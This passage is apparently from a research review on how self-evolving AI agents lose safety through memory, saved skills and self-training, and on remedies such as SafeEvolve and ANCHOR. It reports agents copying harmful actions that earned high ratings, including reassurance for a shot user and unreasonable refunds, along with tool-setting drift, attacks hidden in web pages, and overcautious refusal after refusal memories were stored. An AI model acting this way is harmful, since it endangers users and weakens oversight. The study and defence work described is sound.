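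In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and edit their own instruction files. They gave one agent's edited file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and the success rate against Qwen3-32B fell from 53% to 33%. Of the forum's 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety, which probably explains the improvement.

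### Copying what earned high ratings

To study deployment-time reward hacking, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, but Gemini 2.5 Pro only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models of the time, chose the harmful action that the history had rewarded in over 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the tested models chose the harmful action.

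That comparison shows that a misleading history can cause the behaviour. The researchers chose cases in which the rewarded action was wrong, so the comparison can't establish how often an agent would build up such a history by itself. A real medical agent's memory might also include emergencies in which reassurance earned a bad rating.

Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B built its own memory. They gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings.

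Safety declined more gradually with weight training than with retrieved memories. It fell steadily over 200 steps of Absolute Zero, in which a model writes its own coding tasks and learns by solving them. This difference makes sense because one retrieved memory can completely change the next decision, while one training update changes the weights only slightly. But the weight-training curves were smoothed, which would hide a sudden drop, and the memory result comes from one simulated scenario.

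Liu and colleagues later ran a 40-case test of the same design on 11 newer models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses without and with the misleading histories.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
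| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Average of all 11 | 48 → 81 | 1 → 89 | 0 → 64 | 1 → 32 |

The sales cases are a weaker test of memory because the models gave unsafe responses to nearly half of them even without it. The effect was largest in customer service and smallest in finance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score shows that a model can resist these histories, but Claude was not safe in every test. In Zhao and colleagues' study, it carried out more harmful web instructions after harmless practice. Liu and colleagues also had agents write and save a tool for a harmless task, then gave them a similar but sensitive task. For example, a tool that unpacks archives may be adequate for ordinary ones but let a malicious one overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused its tool unsafely in 40% of 25 cases, and the other models did so in 24% to 56%.

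### Personal preferences that alter tool settings

Accurate memories about a user can also do harm when an agent applies them to the wrong task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When the agent later merges a large product catalogue for that user, it chooses "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation.

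Researchers built 105 scenarios that pair a professional task with memories of an irrelevant personal trait, such as impatience or thrift. Across eight models, these memories shifted 38% to 83% of the critical tool settings towards worse values. Neutral memories of similar length and detail shifted 5% to 12%.

These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues revised each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Part of the effect came from words shared by the memory and the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers removed this overlap by swapping in memories of the same trait from other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

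Real tools have similar weaknesses. An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 as vulnerable. The researchers caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led an agent to make a project containing regulated health data public instead of private.

To find out why this happens, the researchers examined Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity. The memories shifted this activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction would, such as one to be thrifty. Reversing the shift restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 affected calls. The model apparently treats a private preference as a general instruction.

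Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every harmful memory from the benchmark, where private life and work are unrelated. On 50 less clear-cut cases, it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. For example, a memory that a user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics is relevant to planning meals because it suggests that the user is vegetarian, but a filter can easily miss that connection.

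### Prompts and refusal memories

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. With this prompt, SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the 40 hand-written cases, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

A prompt-based remedy worked less well in Liu and colleagues' later test, where it reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 66% to 53%. The rate fell most in sales, from 81% to 54%, but only from 89% to 80% in customer service. Two models became less safe in sales by 20 points each, though with about ten cases per area, that is a difference of about two cases per model.

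Another option is to store examples of refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour rose much less when the memory included harmful tasks the agent had refused, even if it also included harmful tasks the agent had completed. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, which suggests it had become too ready to refuse.

### Checks before storage and reuse

Mao and colleagues' SafeEvolve checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it uses them. A critic marks unsafe passages in each new skill, and a second component may only delete or narrow those passages. During use, the system ranks skills by usefulness minus risk and retires those that repeatedly contribute to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on harmless tasks. The table shows results for the agent OpenClaw after exposure to malicious tasks, averaged over two skill-writing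 methods.

| Version | Harm in the new session (%) | Tasks completed in the new session (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Same controls, judging only usefulness | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3 | 52.0 |

Judging skills only by usefulness accounted for most of the reduction in harm and also raised task completion. Checking them for safety as well reduced harm further, from 8.0% to 4.0%, but that difference is only six tasks out of 150, and SafeEvolve completed far fewer tasks.

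Cheng and colleagues keep every stored memory and attach a warning about its possible risks. With GPT-5.2, removing these warnings lowered the share of acceptable responses from 80.9% to 80.2% after one set of science tasks and made no difference after the next. An external guard had a larger effect on Qwen3-32B, raising the share of acceptable responses after the coding tasks from 39.5% to 76.9%. But the guard also lowered accuracy on one science benchmark from 87.5% to 75.0%.

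Any filter that reads only the text of a record might also miss a shortcut that the text doesn't mention.

### Outside supervision during training

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that training a model's weights with verifiable rewards can improve its reasoning without making it less safe. Shao and colleagues, however, found that self-training made models less safe. Extra safety training afterwards raised one Absolute Zero model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

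*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an intervention during training. A separate language model reviews the proposed tasks, plans, reasoning, outputs and test results. It describes problems without giving solutions, and a summary of its comments goes into the prompt for the next steps. The paper adds this supervisor to Absolute Zero and to R-Zero, a similar self-training method. In the table, "harm" is the average success rate of harmful requests, and "resistance" is the share of reward-hacking cases in which the model did not follow a misleading history. All figures are percentages.

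| Model and method | Harm: original | Self-trained | With ANCHOR | Resistance: original | Self-trained | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Absolute Zero | 15.6 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero | 20.9 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 56.1 | 36.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Absolute Zero | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Absolute Zero | 13.7 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 73.2 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
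| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 20.1 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 56.1 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 19.2 | 12.8 | 7.9 | 61.0 | 34.1 | 73.2 |

Self-training alone made three of the six models more likely to fulfil harmful requests and the other three less likely, but it lowered resistance in five of them. A study that measured only how often models fulfil harmful requests could therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on the model, and fail to detect the more consistent loss of resistance.

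ANCHOR lowered harm in all six models compared with self-training alone. Its clearest success was with Qwen3-8B, where fixed safety instructions raised resistance only to 43.9%. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, resistance reached 58.5% with fixed instructions, nearly as high as with ANCHOR. Even with ANCHOR, three models were less resistant than before self-training.

Shi and colleagues found that comments on test results mattered most. Removing them worsened the five measures of ability and safety by 14.3% on average, compared with 1.7% for removing comments on the final output. Reviewing 30% to 40% of the material gave nearly the full benefit. Reviewing every step increased the average training step for Qwen3-8B only from 17.4 to 19.3 minutes.
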